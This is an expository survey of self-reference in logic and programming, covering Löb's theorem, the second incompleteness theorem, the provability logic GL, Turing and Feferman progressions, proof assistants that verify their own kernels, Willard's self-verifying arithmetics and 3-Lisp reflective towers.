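D1 requires that whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence has a proof in T. Every theory that contains Q meets this condition. D2 requires T to prove that if an implication and its first half both have proofs in T, so does its second half. Writing the two proofs one after the other and adding the second half as the last line gives the new proof.

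D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of T. Under D1, if T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, a conclusion we reach by reasoning about T from outside. D3 requires T itself to carry out this reasoning for a hypothetical proof of φ. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) treats D3 as an internal version of the theorem that all true Σ₁ sentences have proofs. Establishing D3 for a particular theory is the laborious part. Gödel only sketched a proof of his second theorem and promised the details in a sequel that he never published.

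David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first full proof of the second incompleteness theorem in 1939. According to *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi, 2019), D1 and D2 come from their work, and Martin Löb introduced D3 in 1955 to replace their more technical requirements. The replacement mattered because *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs Rosser-style predicates that meet the 1939 conditions but let a theory prove the consistency sentence built from them.

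The three conditions do not include the principle that □φ implies φ. They describe what T can prove about its own proofs, but leave open whether T can infer φ from □φ.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. The Gödel sentence must be true if T is consistent, but H could seemingly be either true and provable or false and unprovable.

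Löb showed that H always has a proof. This follows from a more general theorem, which states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Löb credited the general theorem to the anonymous referee of his paper, who was Henkin.

For the proof, apply the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(y) → φ. This gives the sentence C in line 2.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
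| 2 | C ↔ (□C → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 3 | C → (□C → φ) | Logic, from 2 |
| 4 | □(C → (□C → φ)) | **D1**, from 3 |
| 5 | □C → □(□C → φ) | **D2**, from 4 |
| 6 | □(□C → φ) → (□□C → □φ) | **D2** |
| 7 | □C → (□□C → □φ) | Logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □C → □□C | **D3** |
| 9 | □C → □φ | Logic, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | □C → φ | Logic, from 9 and 1 |
| 11 | C | Logic, from 10 and 2 |
| 12 | □C | **D1**, from 11 |
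| 13 | φ | Logic, from 10 and 12 |

Lines 2 to 9 hold for any φ and show that a proof of C would yield a proof of φ. Only line 10 uses the assumption, to get from "φ has a proof" to φ. C is equivalent to line 10, so T has now proved C, and the rest follows.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 0 = 1". Ordinary reasoning about truth seems to establish both that sentence and 0 = 1. The paradoxical argument works for every φ because the step used in line 10 is always allowed for truth, whereas for provability it is allowed only when T proves □φ → φ.

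Henkin's question is now easy. T proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

Löb's theorem also determines when a theory T can prove □φ → φ, the句 claim that φ is true if T proves it. T proves this exactly when it proves φ. One direction is trivial, since an implication follows from its second half, and Löb's theorem gives the other. PA proves "if 5 + 7 = 12 has a proof in PA, then 5 + 7 = 12", but only because it can already prove that 5 + 7 = 12. Goodstein's theorem states that every number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches 0. It is true, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. PA therefore does not prove that if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds, even though this conditional is true.

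A theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove every sentence and so be inconsistent. This applies to any theory and provability predicate that satisfy the three conditions. Variants of the theorem cover systems that search only for proofs up to a given length.

### The second incompleteness theorem

Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = S0. The usual sentence expressing the consistency of T is ¬□⊥, written Con(T). In classical logic, ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the assumption of Löb's theorem with ⊥ for φ. So if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥. Therefore, no consistent T that satisfies the three conditions proves Con(T). *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives the second theorem in the same way, for any theory that contains Q and has a provability predicate that meets the conditions.

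Conversely, the second theorem implies Löb's. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The new theory proves ¬□φ, which means that T has no proof of φ. But if T has no proof of φ, then adding ¬φ to T cannot produce a contradiction. The new theory can prove this implication too, so it proves its own consistency, and by the second theorem it is inconsistent. Therefore, T proves φ.

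It also follows that a consistent T of this kind cannot prove that any particular sentence has no proof in T. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if some sentence has no proof in T, then T is consistent. T can formalize this argument, so a proof in T of ¬□φ, for any φ, would yield a proof of Con(T), which T cannot prove. This holds even when T disproves φ. For example, PA proves that 0 = S0 is false, but cannot prove that 0 = S0 has no proof in PA.

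The theorem gives no reason to doubt that T is consistent, and it does not rule out a proof of Con(T) by methods that go beyond T. Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof for PA in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. A proof of Con(T) inside T would be weak evidence that T is consistent, since an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency.

A consistent theory can prove that it is inconsistent. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding ¬Con(PA) to PA produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that the enlarged theory is too, which is false. It also disproves its own Gödel sentence, because a theory that satisfies the derivability conditions proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to its consistency. Gödel's original proof of the first theorem therefore had to assume more than consistency.

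Kurahashi points out that three sentences could each be taken to express consistency: no formula and its negation both have proofs, ⊥ has no proof, and some formula has no proof. For an actual theory with classical logic, the three facts are equivalent, but T may not be able to prove this. D2 lets T prove □⊥ → □φ separately for each φ, whereas getting from "⊥ has a proof" to "every formula has a proof" takes a single proof that covers all formulas. As a result, D1 to D3 guarantee that a consistent T cannot prove either of the first two sentences, but they do not guarantee this for the third, which Gödel used when he stated the theorem. Franco Montagna formulated stronger, general versions of the conditions that do guarantee it, and the ordinary provability predicate of PA satisfies them.

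### The logic of provability

The proof of Löb's theorem used nothing about numbers beyond the fixed point and the three conditions. We can therefore study provability in a much simpler language, with letters p, q, … for sentences, the usual connectives, ⊥ and the operator □. The standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its axioms are all the tautologies of propositional logic and all formulas of these two forms:

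- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from A infer □A. The second rule is D1. The first axiom is D2, and the second is Löb's theorem as a statement that T itself proves. D3, □A → □□A, does not have to be an axiom because it follows from the two axioms and the rules.

GL lacks the axiom □A → A, which most logics of knowledge and necessity include. Adding it would make GL inconsistent. One instance of the axiom is □⊥ → ⊥, from which necessitation gives □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom then gives □⊥, and ⊥ follows from □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥.

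We translate a formula of GL into arithmetic by choosing an arithmetical sentence for each propositional letter and reading □ as the provability predicate of PA. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves all its translations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls this the landmark result of the field. The direction from GL to PA is easy, since PA's provability predicate satisfies the derivability conditions and PA proves the internal version of Löb's theorem.

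The harder direction starts from an earlier theorem about finite trees. Suppose each letter is either true or false at each node of a tree, and □A is true at a node if A is true at every node above it. GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every node of every such tree. So if GL does not prove A, there is a tree with A false at its root. Solovay simulated the tree in arithmetic with a function that starts at the root and moves to a higher node only when it reaches a proof in PA that it will not stay at that node. The definition refers to the function's own behaviour, so it needs a fixed point. The function never leaves the root, but PA cannot prove this, and sentences about where the function ends up give a translation of A that PA does not prove.

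For example, take a root with two nodes above it, and let p be true at one of them and false at the other. At the root, □p and □¬p are both false, so GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. By Solovay's theorem, there is an arithmetical sentence S such that PA does not prove □S ∨ □¬S. If PA proved S or ¬S, then by D1 it would also prove □S ∨ □¬S. So PA proves neither S nor ¬S, and is therefore incomplete.

A program can decide what GL proves by searching trees of limited size, though no program can decide what PA proves. The propositional part of a theory's account of its own provability is therefore fully mechanical, but the account is no longer so once the language includes "for all" and "there is". According to the same encyclopedia entry, V. A. Vardanyan published a result in 1986 showing that no program can even list the formulas of that larger language whose translations PA always proves.

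### Computing what a sentence about its own provability amounts to

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem for GL in 1975. If every p in a formula A(p) lies inside a □, then there is a formula B, containing only letters from A(p) other than p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent in GL. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, considers this the most striking use of modal logic in the study of provability. The theorem replaces a self-referential sentence from the diagonal lemma with an equivalent one that has no self-reference. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* emphasizes that there is an explicit procedure for finding B.

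When p is the only letter, we can find B by going up and down the trees. Let the height of a node be the length of the longest path above it. A node at the top has height 0, and a node of height n has nodes of every smaller height above it. For "I am unprovable", we need p ↔ ¬□p to be true at every node:

- At height 0 there is nothing above, so □p is true automatically, and p must be false.
- At height 1 the nodes above have height 0, where p is false. So □p is false, and p is true.
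- At every greater height there is still a node of height 0 above, so □p is false and p is true.

For "I am provable", we need p ↔ □p. At height 0, □p is automatically true, so p is true. At height 1, p is true at every node above, so □p is true and therefore p is too. The same reasoning applies at every greater height.

| Height | "I am unprovable" | ¬□⊥ | "I am provable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | true |
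| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 or more | true | true | true |

The formula ¬□⊥ has the same truth value as "I am unprovable" at every node, because □⊥ is true only at nodes with nothing above them. Since GL proves whatever holds at every node of every tree, the fixed point of ¬□p is ¬□⊥. PA therefore proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). The fixed point of □p is true at every node, so it is equivalent to any theorem, such as 0 = 0, which agrees with Löb's answer to Henkin.

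The calculation also explains why p must lie inside a □. When it does, the value of p at a node depends only on the nodes above it, so there is exactly one way to fill in the values. The liar sentence would require p ↔ ¬p, which makes the value of p at a node depend on itself, and no value satisfies this.

By the same theorem, the sentence C in the proof of Löb's theorem is equivalent to □φ → φ, which is the assumption of Löb's theorem. To check this, we substitute □φ → φ for C on the right of line 2, which gives □(□φ → φ) → φ. By Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) is equivalent to □φ, so the formula reduces to □φ → φ.

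### How strong the theory has to be

The first incompleteness theorem holds for theories even weaker than Q. *The limitless First Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) notes that it holds for one called R. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) prove it for extensions of a similar theory, R₀, and use the program Lean to verify every step. Apart from the laws of equality, R₀ has only axioms about particular numbers: the value of each sum and product, the fact that different numerals name different numbers, and a list of the numbers below each numeral.

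For the second theorem, Saitou and Noguchi assume IΣ₁, which is Q with induction for Σ₁ formulas only. Q alone is too weak for the standard proof, because D2 and D3 require general facts about combining proofs and, as *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* notes, Q does not even prove that addition is associative. There is a version of the second theorem for Q, but logicians disagree about whether the unprovable sentence expresses consistency in such a weak theory.

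GL is also the provability logic of some theories weaker than IΣ₁. One is IΔ₀ + EXP, which restricts induction to formulas that a finite search can check and adds an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. It is an open problem whether Solovay's theorem extends to a slightly weaker theory that replaces 2ˣ with a slower-growing function.

In the table, "mechanical axioms" means that a program can recognize the axioms.

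| Result | Sufficient strength | Other hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski: no formula defines arithmetical truth | No axioms needed | Language has addition and multiplication |
| Tarski: T has no truth predicate for its own language | Q | T is consistent |
| First incompleteness theorem, Gödel's proof | Q; R₀ also suffices | Mechanical axioms; T is 1-consistent |
| First incompleteness theorem, Rosser's proof | Q | Mechanical axioms; T is consistent |
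| Löb's theorem | Q with D1–D3; IΣ₁ secures these for the usual predicate | Mechanical axioms |
| Second incompleteness theorem | As for Löb's theorem | Mechanical axioms; T is consistent |
| Solovay's theorem | IΔ₀ + EXP | Mechanical axioms; T is 1-consistent |
| De Jongh–Sambin theorem | None, as it concerns GL itself | Every p lies inside a □ |

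## The view that full self-reference should be avoided: stacked and weakened theories

The limits on truth and consistency apply to what a theory can define or prove about itself. A stronger theory can prove a weaker one consistent and define truth for it. Many logicians therefore stack theories, so that each describes only those below it. The logician and computer scientist Dan Willard instead weakened arithmetic enough that the resulting theory could prove its own consistency.

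### Languages in levels

Tarski answered the liar paradox by separating languages into levels. Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic. L₁ adds a predicate Tr₀, which is true of exactly the Gödel numbers of the true sentences of L₀. L₂ adds a predicate Tr₁ for the true sentences of L₁, and so on. No language in the hierarchy contains its own truth predicate.

The diagonal lemma still works at every level. In L₁ it gives a sentence M equivalent to ¬Tr₀(⌜M⌝). But M contains the symbol Tr₀, so it is not a sentence of L₀, and Tr₀ is false of its number. M is therefore true. Deriving a contradiction would require Tr₀(⌜M⌝) ↔ M, but the hierarchy provides such biconditionals only for sentences of L₀.

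Adding these biconditionals to PA lets us prove nothing new about numbers. A proof can use only finitely many of them, say for φ₁ to φₙ, and there we can replace Tr₀(x) with the arithmetical formula (x = ⌜φ₁⌝ ∧ φ₁) ∨ … ∨ (x = ⌜φₙ⌝ ∧ φₙ). We can prove more if we add general laws about truth, such as "a conjunction is true exactly when both halves are true", and allow induction for formulas that contain Tr₀. The new theory then proves that the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true, so PA is consistent.

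### Reflection principles

A reflection principle expresses the same trust without a truth predicate. The *local* reflection principle for a theory T consists of the sentences

Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, for every sentence φ.

With ⊥ for φ, this gives the consistency of T. The *uniform* reflection principle covers formulas with a free variable:

∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)), for every formula φ(x).

The dot marks where the numeral for x goes. Uniform reflection can turn infinitely many separate proofs into a proof of one general statement. For each number n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0, and it also proves that all these proofs exist. PA with its uniform reflection principle therefore proves Goodstein's theorem, which PA alone does not prove.

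By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory T of the usual kind proves its own local reflection principle. We can add that principle to T as new axioms, but the enlarged theory still cannot prove its own. Each theory in such a stack proves reflection only for weaker theories, which is a difficulty for an agent that has to approve successors as strong as itself.

### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

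In 1939 Turing studied what happens if we keep adding reflection principles beyond all the finite stages. Ordinals continue the whole numbers for this purpose: after 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The progression starts from PA:

- T₀ is PA.
- T_{α+1} is T_α with the local reflection principle for T_α.
- At an ordinal with no immediate predecessor, such as ω, the theory combines all the earlier ones.

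The reflection principle for T_ω must contain a formula that identifies the axioms of T_ω. This requires a computable description of the stages and their order, called an ordinal notation. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, stress that two descriptions of the same ordinal can produce theories with different theorems. They also use the diagonal lemma to define the axioms, because the formula for each stage must refer to the formula for earlier stages. So the stack depends on self-reference, even though no theory in it includes claims about its own truth or consistency.

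Turing proved that the progression reaches every true Π₁ sentence, that is, every true sentence of the form "for all x, ψ(x)" in which we can check ψ(n) for any given n by calculation. For each such sentence φ there is a description of ω + 1 under which T_{ω+1} proves φ. The proof uses an odd description of T_ω. We go through the numbers in order, and as long as ψ has held so far, we add the axioms of the next finite stage. If ψ ever fails, we add all the axioms of T_{ω+1} instead. Since φ is true, this never happens, and the description lists exactly the axioms of T_ω. But T_{ω+1} can reason as follows:

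1. If φ is false, then T_ω contains all the axioms of T_{ω+1}, including those that imply the consistency of T_ω.
2. In that case T_ω proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.
3. By the reflection principle for T_ω, T_ω is consistent.
4. Therefore, φ is true.

The proof works for any true Π₁ sentence φ, however hard φ is to establish by other means. The obvious objection is that the proof depends on a choice of notation that already assumes φ, since we must know that φ is true to know that the odd description defines T_ω. Someone who doubts φ has no reason to accept the reflection principle in step 3, because if φ is false, the principle applies to an inconsistent theory. No single description works for every φ either, because it would give a consistent theory with mechanically recognizable axioms that proved all true Π₁ sentences, which the first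 incompleteness theorem rules out.

Turing conjectured that his progression reaches every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. Local reflection, which adds axioms of the form Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, is too weak. If T proves φ, the axiom follows from T. If T does not prove φ, the axiom follows from the true Π₁ sentence ¬Prov_T(⌜φ⌝). So every theorem in Turing's progression follows from PA together with the true Π₁ sentences. A formula of arithmetic can define the set of these consequences, so by Tarski's theorem it can't be the set of all true sentences of arithmetic.

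Feferman then replaced local reflection with uniform reflection and proved that this progression does reach every arithmetical truth. His original proof is hard, but Pakhomov and his co-authors give a simpler one:

1. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a computable ordering of numbers. Its elements code finite parts of a possible counterexample to φ, and an infinite descending sequence would yield a complete counterexample. The ordering is therefore a well-order, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence, exactly when φ is true.
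2. Iterating uniform reflection along this ordering, and one step beyond it, proves the principle of induction along the ordering.
3. PA with this induction principle proves φ.

This proof makes the objection to the progressions especially clear. The stages form a legitimate progression only if the ordering is a well-order, which it is only if φ is true.

We also learn little about φ from the length of the progression. Feferman's construction never needs to go beyond the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)), and Pakhomov and colleagues find much smaller bounds when the stages can follow any computable well-order. A true sentence of the form "for all x there is a y such that for all z …" needs at most order type ω + 1. In general, order type ωⁿ + 1 is enough for true sentences with 2n + 1 alternating quantifiers that begin with "for all". Pakhomov and colleagues also show that some true sentences with 2n quantifiers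 of this kind cannot be proved using order types up to ωⁿ.

Feferman also proved that uniform reflection can reach all arithmetical truths along a single path through Kleene's O, a standard system of codes for computable ordinals. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that no such path has even a Σ¹₁ definition, meaning one of the form "there is a set of numbers such that …" followed by an arithmetical condition. We therefore have no usable way to follow such a path, and Feferman emphasized that these results have limited value as a source of knowledge. Progressions remain useful when logicians restrict themselves to natural notations, because the number of steps needed to reach a theory then measures its strength.

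### Proof assistants that verify their own logic

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Its kernel is the small part that decides what counts as a theorem. John Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) uses the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel, which has about 400 lines. HOL Light implements higher-order logic, or HOL, which can quantify over functions and sets as well as individuals. Because of Tarski's and Gödel's theorems, a proof of consistency for the full logic needs something stronger than HOL Light, so Harrison proved two results:

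- HOL Light proves that its logic is consistent without the axiom of infinity.
- HOL Light with one extra axiom proves that its full logic is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that some function from individuals to individuals never takes the same value twice and misses at least one individual, as the successor function misses 0. Harrison's extra axiom states that some type has more members than there are individuals, and that the power set (the set of all subsets) of any set smaller than this type is also smaller than the type. Such a type is large enough for a model of all the types that HOL can build. The first result needs no extra axiom because, if there are only finitely many individuals, a type with as many members as there are whole numbers meets the condition. Every set smaller than that type is finite and so has a finite power set.

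*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) makes a similar division for a core version of HOL in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Without the axiom of infinity, the logic has a model with one individual and is therefore consistent. This does not conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, because a logic with such a model does not contain arithmetic.

Benzmüller and Kirchner also identify where plain Isabelle/HOL is no longer enough to prove consistency. It can prove that the sentences "there are at least n individuals", one for each n, are jointly consistent, even though together they require infinitely many individuals. A derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, and those have a finite model. The axiom of infinity, by contrast, is a single sentence with no finite model. To prove it consistent, they add a type of sets that satisfies the axioms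 of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice (ZFC), though their proof uses only seven assumptions about this type. They do not claim that all seven are necessary.

Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens extended Harrison's soundness result to the rules by which HOL introduces new constants and types. These rules matter because a faulty definition rule can make a consistent logic inconsistent. Their soundness theorem assumes that there is a type with a membership relation that satisfies the axioms of set theory. HOL alone cannot prove this, so they state it as an assumption of the theorem instead of adding an axiom.

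Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) went beyond consistency by building a reflection principle for HOL, which connects the logic with a model of it inside HOL. They had to assume a sufficiently large type, and they tried to give this assumption the same content as the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is an infinite size that we cannot reach from smaller sets by taking power sets or unions of fewer than that many sets. It is much larger than the size Harrison's axiom needs.

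Work on the proof assistant Coq verifies the checker without proving the logic consistent. The motivation is practical, as *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) reports that people have found an average of one critical bug in Coq every year. *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), an earlier paper from the project, presents a checker for most of Coq's kernel, with a proof in Coq that it follows the formal specification. The proof assumes several properties of the theory, including strong normalization, which means that every computation on a well-formed expression finishes. Coq cannot prove strong normalization for its whole theory, since that would imply the theory's consistency. The paper describes the result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base.

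*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for the proof assistant Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the original kernel. Carneiro only partly proved the checker correct. He had also found an error in his earlier proof that an expression's type is essentially unique, so that claim became a conjecture, and the checker's correctness depends on some form of it. He also could not prove that the checker always stops, because some Lean computations go on forever. The program therefore limits the depth of certain recursive calls to 1,000.

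The error did not affect Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent. That proof assumes ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for every finite n. Lean's logic is a kind of stack, with an unending series of universes of types, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that a sentence of second-order arithmetic, which concerns numbers and sets of numbers, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. One direction of the argument uses models of set theory inside Lean, and Bresolin and Mamino have checked its main step in Lean. The other direction uses Carneiro's model of Lean inside set theory.

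Their result is more informative than a proof that each system is consistent if the other is. If ZFC is consistent, for example, so is ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, but nobody should believe everything the second theory proves. Their result lets someone who accepts the inaccessible cardinals also accept a Lean proof of, say, the twin prime conjecture.

Machine-checked proofs of this kind are good evidence against programming errors and mistakes in the rules, but much weaker evidence that the underlying logic is consistent. If HOL were inconsistent, HOL with Harrison's extra axiom would be inconsistent too, and would therefore still prove that HOL is consistent.

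### Willard's self-verifying theories

Willard began publishing arithmetical theories that prove their own consistency in 1993. Their language has no function symbols for addition and multiplication. It uses subtraction and division instead, rounded so that the result is always a whole number: 3 − 5 is 0, and 13 ÷ 3 is 4. Neither operation ever gives a result larger than the number it starts from. Addition and multiplication become relations between three numbers:

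- x + y = z means that z is at least x, and z − x = y.
- x · y = z means, for x and y above 0, that z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x < y.

For example, 3 · 4 = 12 because 12 ÷ 3 is 4 and 11 ÷ 3 is 3. The relation does not hold between 3, 4 and 13, because 12 ÷ 3 is not less than 4. A theory of this kind can check particular products, but it does not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every pair of numbers has a product.

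A theory that does not prove that multiplication is total cannot reason in general about diagonalization. Substituting a formula's number into the formula produces a formula with a much larger number, and the theory cannot show in general that such large numbers exist. The same problem affects condition D3 in the proof of the second incompleteness theorem, since the proof of □φ is longer than the proof of φ and so has a larger code.

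Repeated squaring makes numbers grow much faster than repeated doubling. If we start from 2, doubling ten times gives 2,048, while squaring ten times gives a number with 309 digits. A short proof that uses multiplication can therefore reach numbers large enough to code very long proofs.

Willard's theories can still contain a particular self-referential sentence, since constructing it takes only one substitution. Each theory has an axiom that says, roughly, "no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one". The theory then proves its own consistency in one line. This proof is no evidence that the theory is consistent, and the hard part is showing, using ordinary arithmetic, that the new axiom introduces no contradiction. If we added a similar axiom to PA, the resulting theory would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent.

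The axiom also depends on what counts as a proof. Many of Willard's theories use semantic tableaux. To prove φ by a tableau, we assume the axioms and ¬φ, then break them into simpler sentences, with a new branch for each way an "or" could be true. The proof is complete when every branch contains a contradiction. In a tableau, we cannot prove a lemma first and then use it. Everything that has an ordinary proof also has a tableau proof, but the tableau may be vastly longer. A weak theory may be unable to prove that such long tableaux exist, so it can prove that no *tableau* leads to a contradiction without proving the same for ordinary proofs.

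Willard's *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) examines how fragile this arrangement is. A tableau system can prove every sentence of the form φ ∨ ¬φ, but making these sentences logical axioms fundamentally changes the meaning of "I am consistent", because a proof can then split at any point into one branch with φ and another with ¬φ. If the branch with ¬φ leads to a contradiction, the proof can continue from φ, which amounts to using φ as a lemma.

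These weak theories can still include all the Π₁ theorems of PA, translated into their language, because such sentences contain no claim that larger numbers exist. The statement that multiplication is total does contain one, since it means that for all x and y *there is* a product.

Willard's theories lie close to known limits. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák, showed that if a consistent theory has the usual laws of arithmetic and proves that every number has a successor, it cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs. For tableau proofs, Willard found self-verifying theories that also prove that addition is total. But in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), he reported that two of his tableau systems no longer escape the second incompleteness theorem if we add the assumption that multiplication is total.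 He had already extended the tableau version of the theorem to Q in 2000, according to the references in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013).

The boundary is less clear for still more restricted kinds of proof. The theory IΣ₀ adds induction to Q, but only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds, and it proves that multiplication is total. Willard showed that the tableau version of the second theorem holds for three ways of formulating IΣ₀. But a 2009 paper of his, cited in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), gives special axiomatizations of IΣ₀ for which the version for Herbrand-style proofs does not hold. These proofs replace general sentences with finitely many particular instances, and they can differ exponentially in length from tableaux. The known limits therefore rule out a self-verifying theory with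 total multiplication for ordinary proofs and for the standard tableau systems, but not for every notion of proof and every choice of axioms.

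## The view that a self-description must control the system: reflective towers

In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) required a causal connection between a running program and its description of itself. The description must stay accurate as the program runs, and changing the description must change what the program does next. This ability is called procedural reflection. It shares little more than a name with the reflection principles of logic. Adding a reflection principle to PA produces a new theory but doesn't change what PA itself proves.

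Smith compares reflection to thinking about a fall from a canoe. The thinking helps only if the canoeist can remember what he was doing just before he fell in and paddles differently next time.

He also explains why a theory about one's own proofs does not meet the requirement. Suppose a program for repairing circuits should assume that the power supply works unless it has information to the contrary. The general rule is "if ¬p has no proof, conclude p". We could write this rule as a sentence about which sentences have proofs and add it to a theorem prover's axioms. But the prover would still draw conclusions as before, and would only contain a description of another prover that follows the rule. If its axioms are consistent and include enough arithmetic, it could not even apply the sentence, because by the second incompleteness theorem it never proves that ¬p has no proof.

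Maes, in *Computational reflection*, calls a system causally connected to its domain if its internal representation and the domain are linked so that a change in either has a corresponding effect on the other. For example, a program that steers a robot arm may store the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system is causally connected in this way to a representation of itself, so the representation is always accurate and the system always behaves as the representation specifies.

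Maes notes that a representation never contains complete information about its object, and that a system cannot modify all of itself and still run, so some kernel must stay beyond its control.

By this definition, many ordinary programs are reflective in small, improvised ways. One of Maes's examples is a rule from the medical program MYCIN, which says that if MYCIN doesn't know whether any factor interferes with the patient's bleeding, it should conclude that none does. The rule is about the state of MYCIN's own knowledge, so it is safe to apply only after every other relevant rule has failed. EMYCIN, the software that runs the rules, normally applies them in an arbitrary order, so its designers had to add special code to hold back rules like this one. Maes wants programming languages to support such self-reference in general, so that programmers don't have to add it case by case.

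### What an interpreter written in its own language lacks

Smith worked with Lisp, whose programs are lists, the same structures that Lisp programs use for data. This makes it easy to write an interpreter for Lisp in Lisp. At every step, the interpreter he starts from keeps track of three things:

- the **expression** it is working on
- the **environment**, which records the values of the variables
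- the **continuation**, a function that takes the result of the expression and carries out the rest of the computation.

Lisp puts the operation first, so 2 + 3x is written (+ 2 (* 3 x)). When the interpreter reaches (* 3 x), the environment records the value of x, say 5, and the continuation is "add 2 and return the total". The interpreter computes 15 and passes it to the continuation, which returns 17.

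The interpreter's main procedure, NORMALISE, distinguishes four kinds of expression. It passes an expression already in its simplest form, such as a numeral, straight to the continuation. For a variable, it looks up the value in the environment and passes that on. It works through a sequence one item at a time. For a procedure call, it finds the procedure, works out the arguments, and then runs the procedure's body in an environment that includes them.

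This interpreter completely describes how Lisp programs run, but it does not control any actual run. It is itself a program, so the real Lisp interpreter has to run it. We get the same results whether we run a program directly or through the written interpreter, but we cannot switch between the two partway through a computation. The written interpreter cannot look up a variable that the real one has set, and a command to quit in the interpreted program does not stop the written interpreter. Likewise, putting the universal machine's own description on its tape does not give that description control over the machine.

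Suppose that our program always runs through the written interpreter. The expression, environment and continuation that this interpreter passes around then accurately describe the run, and their contents determine how it continues. If the program could access them, it would have the causal connection that Smith wants. But the code that inspects them is also a program, and it may need to inspect its own run. So the written interpreter also has to run through a written interpreter, and so on without end, which produces a reflective tower.

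### 3-Lisp

Smith's language 3-Lisp behaves as if the entire tower were running. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, the interpreter that runs that interpreter is at level 2, and so on. Every level above 0 initially runs the same code, but each has its own environment and continuation.

A program moves up a level by calling a reflective procedure. An ordinary procedure receives the values of its arguments. A reflective procedure receives the argument expressions as they stand in the program, along with the environment and continuation of the call, and its body runs one level up, as though it were part of the interpreter. To allow this, the interpreter needs only one extra line, which applies any reflective procedure directly to these three things. Here is a simple case:

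```lisp
(define three
  (lambda reflect [args env cont]
    (cont '3)))
```

If we type (+ 2 (three)), the continuation of the call to three is "add 2 and return the total". The body of three passes 3 to that continuation, and 3-Lisp prints 5.

The quotation mark before the 3 is necessary. In the program at level 0, the numeral 3 stands for a number, but the interpreter at level 1 works on the program's text, so its code has to refer to the numeral itself. If we write (cont 3) instead, 3-Lisp reports an error because the continuation expects an expression and receives a number.

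The next procedure abandons the current computation:

```lisp
(define quit
  (lambda reflect [args env cont]
    'quit!))
```

We can try it inside a division by zero, (+ 1 (/ (quit) 0)):

1. A loop at level 1 reads the expression and calls NORMALISE on it.
2. NORMALISE works its way in to (quit). The continuation is now "divide by 0, add 1 and return the result to the loop".
3. Since quit is reflective, its body runs at level 1, with that continuation as the value of cont.
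4. The body never calls cont. It returns quit!, which therefore becomes the result of the loop's call to NORMALISE.
5. The loop prints QUIT! and reads the next expression. The division never takes place.

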